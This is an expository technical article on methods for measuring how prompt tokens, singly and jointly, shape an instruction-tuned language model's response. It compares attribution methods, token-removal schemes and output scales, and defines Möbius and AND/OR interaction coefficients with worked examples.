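# Measuring which prompt tokens jointly shape an instruction-tuned language model's response

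## Prompts, responses and single-token attribution

Token attribution methods score how much each part of a prompt, usually a token (a word or fragment of a word), contributed to a language model's response. The result is usually a list with one number per token. This works well when tokens contribute independently, but often they don't. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) uses the running example of a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". When a model is asked whether the review is positive, a single-token method gives both "never" and "fails" positive scores. But "fails" is negative in most sentences. It counts as positive here only because "never" comes before it, and when a researcher masks "never", the model's answer changes to negative. The list of scores doesn't show that the two words work as a pair. An interaction is the effect the words have together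 beyond what each accounts for alone.

Kang and colleagues ran their sentiment tests on a small classifier, so the sentence illustrates the problem but is not evidence about chat models. A similar case occurs with a Llama model, which generates text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) compares which tokens different methods rank in their top tenth. One method picked out both words of "never boring" in a favourable review. On a long unfavourable one, other methods tended to pick isolated words such as "positive" and could miss the phrase that explained the verdict. Even when a method picks out both "never" and "boring", the reader still has to guess that they belong together.

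### From prompt to response

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a single word may be split into several tokens. For example, the documentation of Captum, a software library for attribution, shows the Llama 2 tokenizer splitting "Palm" into "_Pal" and "m" in a prompt about a man who lives in Palm Coast, Florida. A separate score for "m" means very little, and some joint effects between tokens arise only because the tokenizer split a word.

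The model uses the tokens so far to compute a number z_k, called a logit, for each token k in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by dividing exp(z_k) by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j in the vocabulary. The relative probability of two tokens depends only on the difference between their logits, and a difference of 2 makes one about 7.4 times as probable as the other. The software picks the next token according to these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again, until the response is complete. The log-probability of the whole response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the prompt and the earlier response tokens. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) uses this sum as the quantity to explain. For a one-word answer, a single logit can be used instead.

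A base model has learned only to continue text, so when given a review and a question about it, it may well produce a second question. Developers turn it into an instruction-tuned model by training it further on requests paired with good responses, and often then on people's preferences between responses. They also fix a chat template, the format used for every conversation given to the model. Software wraps each message in special tokens, which don't represent ordinary text but mark where the message begins and ends and whose it is. A system prompt, if there is one, usually comes first and contains standing instructions from whoever deploys the model. The user's message comes next, followed by a marker that opens the model's turn, where generation starts.

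A user who types one short sentence may also send the model many tokens they never see. These tokens can influence the response too, so anyone running an attribution study has to decide whether to score them. Admoni and colleagues skip punctuation and formatting markers, which keeps the scores readable but leaves the effect of those tokens unmeasured.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines an attribution method as a function that takes a model, an input, a division of that input into parts and a generated sequence, and returns a numerical score for each part. A high score should mean that removing the part makes the generated sequence much less probable. The score is meant to measure a part's causal effect on the output, not whether the part supports what the output says. If a model misinterprets a sentence in the prompt and generates a false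 statement as a result, that sentence should score high even though it doesn't support the statement.

### Five ways to score a single token

Let N be the set of tokens under study. For any subset S of N, let v(S) be a number that summarises the model's output when only the tokens in S remain, such as the log-probability of the original response. The results also depend on how tokens are removed and which number is used.

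Leave-one-out masking is the simplest method. The score of token i is v(N) − v(N without i), which takes one extra run of the model per token. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats it as the benchmark for methods that need less computation, because it depends only on the model's outputs and not on how the network computes them. However, it can miss the influence of redundant tokens. Captum's documentation gives the example of a model that predicts golf as a hobby if a man is a lawyer or lives in Palm Coast. If only one fact is removed, the model still predicts golf from the other, so both can score zero even though removing both would change the answer.

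The Shapley value, borrowed from game theory, deals with this by averaging. Start with every token masked, restore the tokens one at a time in some order, and note how much v changes when token i comes back. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over all n! orderings of the n tokens. An equivalent formula sums over the coalitions S that lack i:

φ(i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

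The scores add up to v(N) − v(none). Calculating them exactly requires v for every coalition, which for 20 tokens means 2²⁰, or about a million, runs of the model. Practical versions, including most SHAP methods, estimate the scores from a sample of coalitions.

Shapley values and leave-one-out can give different results even for a two-token prompt. Suppose v(none) = 0, v(A) = 3, v(B) = 3 and v(both) = 4. Whichever token is restored first adds 3, and the other then adds 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each token a Shapley value of 2. Leave-one-out gives each token 1, because masking either one from the full prompt lowers v from 4 to 3. Both calculations are correct, but neither result shows why they differ. They differ because A and B largely repeat each other, so together they are worth 4 instead of 6. The Shapley values can't reveal this overlap, since they would be 2 for any equal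 values of v(A) and v(B), as long as v(none) = 0 and v(both) = 4.

| v(A) | v(B) | v(both) | Shapley value, each token | Leave-one-out, each token | What the tokens do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | overlap |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | add up independently |
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 | work only as a pair |

The Shapley value is 2 in every row. Someone with both lists could at least notice a gap between them, and with two tokens the gap has only one possible source. But with 300 tokens, a gap at one token could come from any of the other 299 or from groups of them.

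LIME and related methods fit a simple equation to the model's behaviour. The researcher masks random subsets of the prompt, records the output each time, and fits v ≈ b + w₁m₁ + … + wₙmₙ, where mᵢ is 1 if token i is present and 0 if it is masked, and the weights w are the scores. LIME gives more influence to masked prompts that stay close to the original. LASSO, a standard form of regression, penalises the total size of the weights. This sets most of them to exactly zero, so the fit can succeed with few runs. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applied LASSO to whole sentences. For a Llama 3 response about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to score 98 sentences, and the effect of removing the two that mattered came close to the sum of their separate effects. So additive scores are sometimes adequate, at least for sentences. For the overlapping tokens A and B,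 an ordinary least-squares fit to all four outputs gives each token a weight of 2, with b = 0.5, and misses every output by 0.5 because the equation has no term for the pair.

Integrated gradients needs access to the inside of the network. A gradient measures how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in a token's embedding, the vector that represents it. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, get such scores for every token from one backward pass, the calculation that networks also use in training. But a gradient can be zero at the actual input even though the input matters, because the output has levelled off there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore add up gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ to the real input x:

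IG(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the output and i is one coordinate of the input. A token's score is the sum of the scores for its embedding's coordinates. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′). In the paper, computing them took between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations per input.

The weak point of integrated gradients is the baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that models that generate text one token at a time never learn an embedding that means "no information here". Zero vectors and padding tokens are therefore strange inputs to them. This may help explain why integrated gradients often ranked irrelevant tokens highest for instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models in *DMDIntel* (2026), though that comparison is small and the paper promotes a rival method.

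Relevance propagation starts from the logit of the chosen output and distributes it backward through the network, layer by layer, until every input token has a share. In a linear layer, each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution to the sum. Transformers also multiply quantities together, and AttnLRP (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) splits the relevance of each product equally between its two factors. The whole procedure takes about as much computation as one backward pass. In principle the shares add up to the logit, but bias terms and the softmax inside attention absorb some of it. According to *Revisiting LRP*, earlier versions for transformers also lost the relevance of a token's position.

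You et al. show how splitting credit equally at each multiplication distributes a joint effect. For the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the inputs receive 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes 2 × (3 × 4), even though the function is the same. Leave-one-out gives each input 24, or 72 in total, because setting any input to zero makes the product zero. The Shapley value and integrated gradients, with zero as the baseline, both give each input 8. The effect belongs entirely to the three inputs together, but all of these methods attribute it to them individually.

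The differences also appear in real models. Admoni and colleagues asked two instruction-tuned Llama models to answer multiple-choice questions and then explain their answers, and compared the token scores for the answer with those for the explanation. On one set of commonsense questions, the average rank correlation between the two sets of scores for the 8-billion-parameter model was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with a version of integrated gradients. When they trained models to bring the two sets of scores closer, gains under one method did not transfer to the other. A single such correlation is therefore weak evidence of how consistent a model is.

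### Attention weights

A transformer computes attention weights on every run, so they look like a shortcut to attribution. In each layer, every position collects information from earlier positions, and the attention weight α(i, j) is the share that position i gives to position j. The weights for each position i are positive and sum to one. But a model has many weights for each pair of positions. Llama 3.2 3B, with 28 layers of 24 attention heads each, has 672.

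The dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions goes back to 2019. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) found that the weights often failed to correlate with gradient-based scores, and that very different weights could yield the same prediction. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) replied that the test treated the weights as independent of the parameters that compute them. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that the debate mostly concerned encoder classifiers, which do not generate text.

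Work on current generative models gives better reasons for caution about attention weights. An attention head multiplies each token's weight by a value vector and sums the results, so a token with a large weight may add little if its vector is short, or may partly cancel the rest of the sum if its vector points the other way. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) show in *Contribution Weights* that the first token of a text often receives a large share of attention but adds very little to the output. They then blanked out tokens in four models according to four measures of importance, and raw attention was the worst guide. The main comparison did not blank out the first token or others like it, and doing so would have made attention look even worse.

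Combining attention across layers introduces another distortion. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) compared attention-based scores with the effect of replacing tokens, in one base model and three instruction-tuned ones. Attention flow, a method that adds up all the routes by which information can travel from a token to the answer, ranked tokens purely from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts given to Qwen3 models. This happens because earlier tokens have far more routes to the answer. In a 28-layer model, the token just before the answer position has 28 routes to it, while a token 100 places back has about 3 × 10²⁷. A score based on only the strongest route did far better. Its rank correlations with the replacement effects were 0.52 to 0.68, not far below the 0.59 to 0.71 between two random replacements of the same token. However, the models only had to look up a letter in a list or copy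 a word from a paragraph, which are easy tasks for attention.

So attention does carry information about influence, but we have to learn which heads carry it. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry learned a coefficient for each head, using 64,000 runs on masked prompts as training data. The resulting scores matched those from fresh masking on instruction-tuned Llama and Phi models, including one for which a plain average over heads did badly. The method still predicts the effect of removing two tokens by adding their scores, so "never" and "fails" would again get separate scores.

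## Removing tokens and scoring the response

No experiment measures an interaction directly. A researcher measures v(S), one number for each coalition S, and calculates the interaction from several of these numbers. For two tokens A and B, the simplest formula is

v(both) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

The interaction between tokens A and B is the effect of restoring both, minus the effects of restoring A alone and B alone. All four numbers depend on how the researcher removes tokens, how they turn the response into a number, and which tokens they allow to vary. Two studies can therefore apply the same formula to the same prompt and model and still disagree about whether "never" and "fails" interact. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) found that the removal scheme made little difference on models that match images with text, but points out that each scheme measures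 something different.

### Four ways to remove a token

Deletion removes a token and closes the gap. "Her acting never fails to impress" becomes "Her acting fails to impress", which is an ordinary sentence. But every later token moves to an earlier position, and the tokenizer may split the new text differently. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids deletion for these two reasons. Deletion can also create new joint effects, because it puts words side by side that were apart in the original prompt.

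Replacing a token with a filler keeps the other tokens in their positions, but it is hard to find a filler that means nothing. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced words in multiple-choice questions with what they call a mask token, across 50 open models. This was whatever spare token each model had. Llama 2 got the token for unknown text, Llama 3 got a reserved token, and many Qwen models got the padding token, which also marks the end of a text. That marker usually separates unrelated documents in training, so using it to replace "never" in "Her acting never fails to impress" may also make the model process "Her acting" and "fails to impress" as unrelated text. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models got this end-of-text marker, while the 8-billion-parameter ones got a token for padding images, which could account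 for some of the difference between their interaction scores. *DMDIntel* used whitespace instead, which is at least common in ordinary text.

A meaningless filler still shows that a word is missing, and the gap can reveal which word it was. *RORA* (2024) describes this problem with English negation. In "The film did ▢ work", the auxiliary "did" and the gap before the main verb make "not" a good guess. In pilot experiments, models trained on masked text learned to use such clues. When a model can guess the masked word, masking removes less information than intended, and the word's score is too small.

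A baseline embedding replaces the token's vector, usually with zeros, instead of replacing the token itself. This keeps token positions the same, but a vector of zeros is as unusual an input here as it is in integrated gradients.

Blocking attention stops other positions from collecting information from a token without changing the text. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* prefers this method because it keeps positions and tokenization the same. The researcher must still choose which positions to block from attending to the token. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) blocks only the position that is about to generate the target token. It sets that position's attention weights on the removed part to zero and rescales the rest to sum to one. If the removed part had 0.2 of the attention, every other weight is divided by 0.8. However, tokens after the removed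 part still pass on some of the information they collected from it. The paper ignores this error as small, but it may not be small for interactions. If a researcher blocks "never" only at the answer position, the vector at "fails" may already represent "never fails", in which case the joint effect of the two words remains.

### Why masked prompts are unfamiliar to the model

A model's output on a masked prompt is informative only if the model can still interpret that prompt. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) compared ways of removing tokens on BERT and RoBERTa, two encoders pretrained to predict masked words. It used accuracy on the reduced inputs as a rough measure of how closely they resembled the models' training data. Replacing tokens with the mask token and blocking attention to them preserved accuracy best.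 On a sentiment task, zero embeddings left BERT up to 10.45 percentage points less accurate than the mask token did, and deletion left RoBERTa up to 4.72 points less accurate than blocked attention did. Training the models on inputs with missing tokens almost erased these differences, but it also changes the model, so it doesn't help someone explain a model they already use.

Instruction-tuned decoders usually lack BERT's advantage of having a token trained to stand for a missing word, because they learn from complete text. The model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* is an exception, because its training repeatedly replaced tokens with a mask.

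*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) erased important tokens, replaced them with fillers or blocked attention to them, then measured how improbable the altered inputs were under an instruction-tuned Gemma model. The inputs were often out of distribution for the model, even when blocking attention left the text itself unchanged. For a predictor fine-tuned on the task, the choice of method made little difference. The paper proposes having a second model, an editor, write a replacement that reads naturally, and these inputs stayed in distribution for Gemma too. However, a natural replacement adds information of its own. If the editor changes "never" to "often", the score reflects the difference between those two words, and an editor that chose another word would produce a different score.

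Unfamiliar inputs are a bigger problem for interactions than for leave-one-out scores. In a 300-token prompt, leave-one-out masks one token at a time. Applying the formula at the start of this section to the whole prompt requires v(A) and v(B), with 299 tokens masked, and v(none), with all 300 masked. An instruction-tuned model given one word among fillers may well respond with a request for clarification. The original response then becomes improbable for a reason that has little to do with A or B. A researcher can instead keep the other 298 tokens in place and vary only A and B, but this measures their joint effect only in that context.

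### Turning a response into a number

The most common score is the log-probability of the original response. The researcher generates one response to the full prompt, then computes its log-probability given each masked prompt. Because the response is already known, this takes only one run of the model per coalition.

For a multiple-choice question, scoring a single token is enough. Qin and colleagues use its log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct answer. When the model answers wrongly, this score measures its support for the correct answer, which may have different causes from the answer it gave.

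*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* uses the logits of the predicted tokens and averages the scores over up to 100 generated tokens. Averaging makes short and long responses comparable, but it also dilutes effects on single words. If "never" raises the logit of "positive" by 5 and affects nothing else in a 100-token response, its average effect is 0.05. If masking a token lowers every logit in the vocabulary by 2, a v based on raw logits also falls by 2, even though the probabilities don't change. Using the difference between the logits of two candidate answers avoids this second problem.

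Many commercial models return only text. A researcher can then generate a new response to each masked prompt and measure how similar it is to the original, for example by turning both into vectors and comparing them. "The review is positive" and "The review is negative" share most of their words, so a crude measure of similarity can miss the only change that matters. Another model can judge the responses instead. *MaxShapley* (2025) studied this approach for search engines that write answers from several sources, and found that generating and judging a new answer for every subset of sources gave unstable scores. It instead lists the key points in the answer the user saw, judges how well each source supports each point, and calculates the scores for all subsets from those judgements. This is more stable, but a source can score well for supporting a point that the model would have made without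 it.

Sampling also adds noise. *llmSHAP* (2025) notes that the same coalition can produce different responses on different runs, which breaks some of the Shapley value's guarantees. For instance, two tokens with identical roles may get different scores. Storing and reusing one output per coalition restores those guarantees, but the stored output may be unusual. This noise affects interactions more than single-token scores. An interaction between two tokens combines four values of v, and one between three tokens combines eight. If the values have independent random errors of the same typical size, the interaction's error is twice that size for two tokens and about 2.8 times for three.

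*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) avoids repeated queries by training a smaller model on a chatbot's prompts and responses. The smaller model learns to score how well the sentences of a prompt and a response fit together, and a second network then picks out the prompt sentences that matter for a chosen part of the response. Masked prompts are unfamiliar to the smaller model too, so the researchers can periodically retrain it on the chatbot's real responses to them. They describe the result as observational because a prompt sentence may fit a response well without having influenced it.

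### What a fixed response leaves out

Scoring the original response takes little compute and avoids sampling noise, but it doesn't show what the model would generate instead. If masking "never" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.9 to 0.3, the new response might be "negative", "mixed", or a request for the rest of the review.

The score also mixes meaning with wording. Suppose masking a word makes the model likely to write "It's a good review" instead of the original "The review is positive". The log-probability of the original response falls, although the verdict is the same. A long response contains many such choices of phrasing, and two tokens may interact strongly in their effect on style but hardly at all in their effect on content.

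Earlier words in the response also influence later ones. Once the fixed response contains "positive", the model can predict much of the explanation that follows without using the review. If the researcher scores only the last few words, the score understates the influence of a prompt token that acted through the earlier words. This matters most for models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

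In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) tested how far fixed-response scores agree with what happens when the model responds again. They used seven prompts and eight models, all with fewer than 2 billion parameters. They swapped each prompt token for its most plausible alternatives and counted how often the model still produced exactly the original response. Replacing tokens with high scores changed the response most often, while replacing tokens with scores near zero usually had less effect. The two approaches therefore broadly agreed for short prompts and small models. However, the test counts a paraphrase as a change, so it can't separate meaning from wording either.

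### The same tokens on three scales

Suppose a response has probability 0.01 when both A and B are masked, 0.05 when only A is kept, 0.10 when only B is kept and 0.50 when both are kept. The table shows the results of applying the formula to these probabilities, their natural logarithms and their log-odds. The logarithms are rounded.

| Scale | Neither | A | B | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
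| Probability | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Log-probability | −4.61 | −3.00 | −2.30 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Log-odds | −4.60 | −2.94 | −2.20 | 0.00 | about 0.55 |

On the probability scale, A and B show strong synergy, because A adds 0.04 on its own and 0.40 when B is present. On the log-probability scale, they don't interact. A multiplies the response's probability by five and B multiplies it by ten, regardless of whether the other is present, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The log-odds scale falls in between, because A multiplies the odds by about 5.2 on its own and by 9 when B is present.

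Changing the scale can even reverse the sign of the interaction, with both results correct. For example, if a response has probability 0.5 with neither token, 0.9 with either one alone and 0.99 with both, the interaction is −0.31 in probability, which looks like redundancy, but +0.20 in log-odds, which looks like synergy.

Probability is a good scale for questions about what users will see. If a company wants to know how much more often two phrases together lead to a harmful response, 0.36 is the relevant number. But this scale makes changes in rare responses look small, since a tenfold rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 counts as only 0.0009. It also doesn't work for long responses. If each of 100 tokens has probability 0.5, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so every effect on it is practically zero.

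Log-probability is therefore the practical choice for whole responses. Zero interaction on this scale means that each token multiplies the probability by its own constant factor. But log-probability has no lower limit, so one masked prompt that makes a single response token almost impossible can dominate the result. The scale also treats a response and its alternatives differently. In the example, the probability of any other response is 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50, which gives an interaction of −0.55, although the interaction for the response itself is 0.

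In log-odds, the interaction for "any other response" is the same number as for the scored response, with the opposite sign. This symmetry makes log-odds a good fit for yes-or-no questions and single answer tokens. Log-odds are also closer to the model's own calculation. With only two possible answers, they equal the difference between the answers' logits, so two tokens that each add a fixed amount to that difference have no interaction in log-odds, though they would still have one in probability. If the effects of A and B had added up in log-odds, the probability with both tokens would have been 0.37, and the interaction in probability would have been 0.23. Well over half of the 0.36 in the example therefore comes from the shape of the curve that converts log-odds into probabilities. This part is an artefact when testing whether the model combines two words in a special way, but it is as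 real as the rest when counting harmful responses.

The choice of scale also affects single-token scores. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied integrated gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, a model that sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. The model answered 120 factual questions in at most 16 tokens each. Nguyen scored the prompt tokens for the logit, the log-probability and the probability of the same generated tokens. The rank correlation between the scores was 0.57 for logit and log-probability, 0.62 for logit and probability, and 0.47 for log-probability and probability.

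The last figure is surprising because a higher probability always means a higher log-probability. With leave-one-out, the two scales would rank the tokens identically, from the largest drop to the largest rise. Integrated gradients can rank them differently because the gradient of a probability is the gradient of its logarithm times the probability. The probability scale therefore gives more weight to the parts of the path from the baseline where the response is already likely. Interactions are even more sensitive to the choice of scale, since changing it can flip the sign of even the simple four-value formula.

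### Which tokens can receive a score

Last, the researcher chooses which tokens to score. Nguyen lists five things a study must state before its scores have a definite meaning: the quantity it explains, what it holds fixed, the output it targets, the process that generates the output, and the tokens eligible for a score. These make up the "attribution contract" in the paper's title.

To see how much eligibility matters, Nguyen first scored every token in the model's context at each generation step, including the part of the answer already written. On average, this generated prefix received 29% of the total attribution, counting positive and negative scores alike. The question received 25% and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to chat-template tokens, much of it to the marker at the start of the text. An analysis of only the question and the answer would therefore cover about half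 of the total.

Nguyen then held the prefix fixed, so that the model still used it but only prompt tokens could receive scores. This changed the ranking of the prompt tokens, which simply hiding the prefix scores and rescaling the others would not have done. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the earlier one, and on average the two top-five lists shared a little over half their tokens (an overlap of 0.56).

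Nguyen warns that this makes it easy to misread an attribution map. Suppose a model includes a false statement in its summary of a document, and the map for the false word shows high scores for the words just before it in the summary and low scores for the document. The low scores don't rule out the document's influence, because the map shows only what helped the model predict the next word. To find out which passage caused the error, the researcher has to hold the summary up to that word fixed and score the document alone.

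The percentages come from one model, one method and very short answers, and would probably be different for a long essay. They also rely on a zero baseline, which has the problems described above. Integrated gradients didn't work as intended on this model either. The scores should add up to the change in the logit, but in a check on 60 of the questions, the typical error was still 47% of that change after 200 steps. This was mainly because the model kept switching experts along the path. The rankings were still informative, since removing the highest-scoring tokens did more damage than removing random tokens for 91% of the targets.

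Other studies differ in which tokens they allow to be removed. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which tests explanations of models that reason about images, excludes chat-template tokens and keeps the generated text fixed because that is the text being explained. Qin and colleagues vary only the words of the question and its answer options, and keep labels such as "Answer:" in every masked prompt. They score whole words because different tokenizers split the same word differently.

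The choice of which tokens to mask changes which effects a study can find. Suppose v = 4 when two tokens are both present and 0 otherwise. The interaction is then 4, and neither token has any effect alone. If one of them belongs to the template and the researcher never masks it, the other appears to be worth 4 by itself and the interaction disappears from the results. A pure single-token effect may therefore include interactions with tokens that the study never masked.

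Shilpika and colleagues make a different set of choices. They score the log-probability of the whole original response, hold that response fixed and give scores to prompt tokens only. What is unusual is the removal step, which uses no filler. To remove the token at position i, they average over everything that could have stood there:

A(i) = log [ P(r | prompt) / Σ P(r | prompt with t at position i) × P(t | rest of prompt) ]

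Here r is the response and the sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary. The model predicts each token only from those before it, so P(t | rest of prompt) has to be derived with Bayes' rule. It is proportional to the probability that t follows the earlier tokens, multiplied by the probability that the later prompt tokens follow once t is in place. Implausible replacements get almost no weight, so the average mostly covers prompts that are likely under the model.

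Unlike masking, this definition gives a low score to a word that is predictable from the rest of the prompt, even if the response depends on it. Suppose that "never" and "often" are the only words that fit in the review, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and that the response "positive" has probability 0.9 after "never" and 0.1 after "often". The average probability of "positive" is 0.58, and the score of "never" is log(0.9 / 0.58), or about 0.44. If the rest of the review makes "never" 98% certain, the average rises to 0.884 and the score drops to 0.02, although the response depends on the word as much as before. Consistent with this, Shilpika and colleagues found that in the newer models, most tokens with scores near zero were easy to predict from the rest of the prompt.

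A negative score means the response would have been more probable, on average, with another token in that position. One prompt began with the label "Passage:", which the tokenizer of a small instruction-tuned Llama model splits into "Pass" and "age". The model gave a confused answer, and "age" had a negative score, with "entence" as a preferred replacement. The answer became coherent when the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", and it was equally coherent when they replaced only "age" to make "Passentence".

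The method's main drawback is the amount of computation it requires. Each score requires computing the probability of the response with the removed token replaced by every token in the vocabulary in turn, which for Llama 3 models means about 128,000 replacements. Shilpika and colleagues suggest limiting the sum to the most probable replacements. Extending the definition to interactions would make this limit necessary, since removing two tokens together would otherwise mean averaging over every pair of replacements, or about 16 billion prompts.

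## What counts as an interaction between tokens

The interaction between two tokens is the pairwise difference from the previous section:

I(A, B) = v(both) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

The interaction between tokens A and B measures how much B changes the effect of A. With B masked, restoring A changes v by v(A) − v(none), which is A's pure single-token effect. With B present, restoring A changes v by v(both) − v(B). The interaction is the second change minus the first. Swapping A and B gives the same number, so you can't tell from the score whether "never" modifies "fails" or the other way round.

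### Synergy, redundancy and the sign

Let v be the log-odds that a model calls the film review positive. Suppose v is 0 with "never" and "fails" both masked, −1 with only "never" present, −2 with only "fails" present, and +2 with both. If the two effects added up, v would be −3 with both words present. It is actually +2, so the interaction is 2 − (−3) = +5. "Never" lowers v by 1 on its own but raises it by 4 when it negates "fails". This kind of interaction, in which words add more together than separately, is called synergy.

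Redundancy between tokens usually makes their interaction negative. The overlapping tokens in the first section were worth 3 each on their own and 4 together, so their interaction is 4 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −2. This value measures their overlap, which their Shapley values couldn't show.

However, the sign alone doesn't distinguish synergy from redundancy. Suppose "boring" and "disappointing" each lower v by 3 on their own, and lower it by 4 together. They overlap just as much, but the interaction is −4 + 3 + 3 = +2. The sign also depends on which answer the researcher scores. If the researcher scores the log-odds of "negative" instead, all four values for "never fails" change sign and the interaction becomes −5, although the words are no more redundant than before. Researchers therefore need to interpret an interaction alongside the single-token effects. If it has the same sign as both, the tokens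 reinforce each other. If it has the opposite sign, they may overlap, or one may reverse the other, and comparing v(both) with v(A) and v(B) usually shows which.

### Möbius coefficients

The same idea extends to any set of tokens. The Möbius coefficient of a set S is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S

where |S| is the number of tokens in S. For one token this gives v(A) − v(none), and for two it gives the pairwise difference. For three tokens it is

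v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(none)

The coefficient of a set S is v(S) minus the coefficients of all smaller subsets of S, including the empty set, whose coefficient is v(none). Game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend, after John Harsanyi, who used it in 1963 to study bargaining among more than two players.

In *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, Li and Zhang (2023) illustrate larger sets with the sentence "sit down and take it easy". The words "take", "it" and "easy" mean "calm down" only as a group, so masking any one of them removes that meaning. In the purest case, v is 1 when all three tokens are present and 0 otherwise. Each single token then has an effect of 0, each pair has an interaction of 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0, and the triple has an interaction of 1. A researcher who calculated interactions only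 for pairs, with all other tokens masked, would therefore find none.

If the third token, C, stays in the prompt, the pairwise difference for A and B changes to 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Li and Zhang state that, in general, the coefficient of a set with C added equals the set's interaction when C is present minus its interaction when C is masked. Here that is 1 − 0 = 1. For the same reason, varying only two tokens in a full 300-token prompt gives the sum of the coefficients of every set that contains both. We can't tell from this sum whether the effect belongs to the pair or to a larger group. The next section compares the ways interaction indices summarise these larger groups.

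Qin and colleagues asked a language model which of four animals (chickens, dogs, frogs and turtles) does not lay eggs, and calculated interactions for the log-odds of the correct option. The pair "lay" and "eggs" had an interaction of 0.62. The four words "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" had an interaction of 0.52, which makes sense because it takes all four to state why dogs are the answer. When the heading "Answers" was changed to "ANSWERS", the pair's interaction barely changed, to 0.61, but the four-word interaction fell to −0.06. Because the heading was never masked, each value describes the words only within the template used.

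### Why the coefficients add back up to v

For any coalition T, the coefficients of all its subsets add up to v(T):

v(T) = Σ I(S), summed over all subsets S of T, including the empty set

With "never fails", the four coefficients are 0, −1, −2 and +5, which add up to +2.

To prove this in general, replace each I(S) with its definition and count how often each v(L) appears, for L a subset of T. It appears once for every set S that contains L and lies within T. The sign is plus if S has an even number of tokens more than L, and minus if it has an odd number. Suppose T has d more tokens than L. There are C(d, m) ways to choose m of these extra tokens, so the total multiplier of v(L) is

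C(d, 0) − C(d, 1) + C(d, 2) − … = (1 − 1)^d

This is 0 whenever d is at least 1, so every smaller coalition cancels out. That leaves only v(T), for which d = 0 and the multiplier is 1. Qin and colleagues use this argument and call the result universal matching because it holds for all 2ⁿ masked versions of a prompt.

No other set of scores has this property, because the fully masked prompt fixes the score of the empty set. Each one-token coalition then fixes that token's score, each two-token coalition fixes that pair's score, and so on up to the whole prompt. The property holds for any table of numbers, even random ones, so it can't by itself be evidence about how a model reasons.

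The coefficients also explain why single-token methods gave both "never" and "fails" positive scores in the film review. The Shapley value splits each coefficient equally among the tokens in its set. "Never" gets −1 + 5/2 = 1.5 and "fails" gets −2 + 5/2 = 0.5, although each word lowers v on its own.

A full list of coefficients is as long as the list of outputs it came from. Ten words give 1,024 coalitions and 1,024 coefficients. The list only helps a reader if most of the coefficients are close to zero. The coefficients for large sets are also the least certain, since they combine the most outputs. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) warns that even slight noise can distort them.

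### AND and OR interactions

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University treats interactions as logical rules. The Möbius coefficient I(S) is the weight of an AND rule, which changes the model's score by I(S) if all the tokens in S are present and otherwise has no effect. An OR rule applies if at least one of its tokens is present. Li and Zhang illustrate an OR rule with the sentence "I think this movie is boring and disappointing". Either adjective is enough to make the review negative, so the effect disappears only when both are masked.

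Like the AND weights, the OR weights have an exact formula:

I_OR(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(N without T), summed over all subsets T of S

Here N is the full set of tokens, and S contains at least one token. The formula starts from the full prompt and removes tokens, whereas the Möbius coefficient starts from the masked prompt and adds them. For a single token i, the formula gives v(N) − v(N without i), which is the leave-one-out score. The OR weights also reproduce v on every coalition. The value v(T) equals v(none) plus the sum of the weights of all sets that share at least one token with T.

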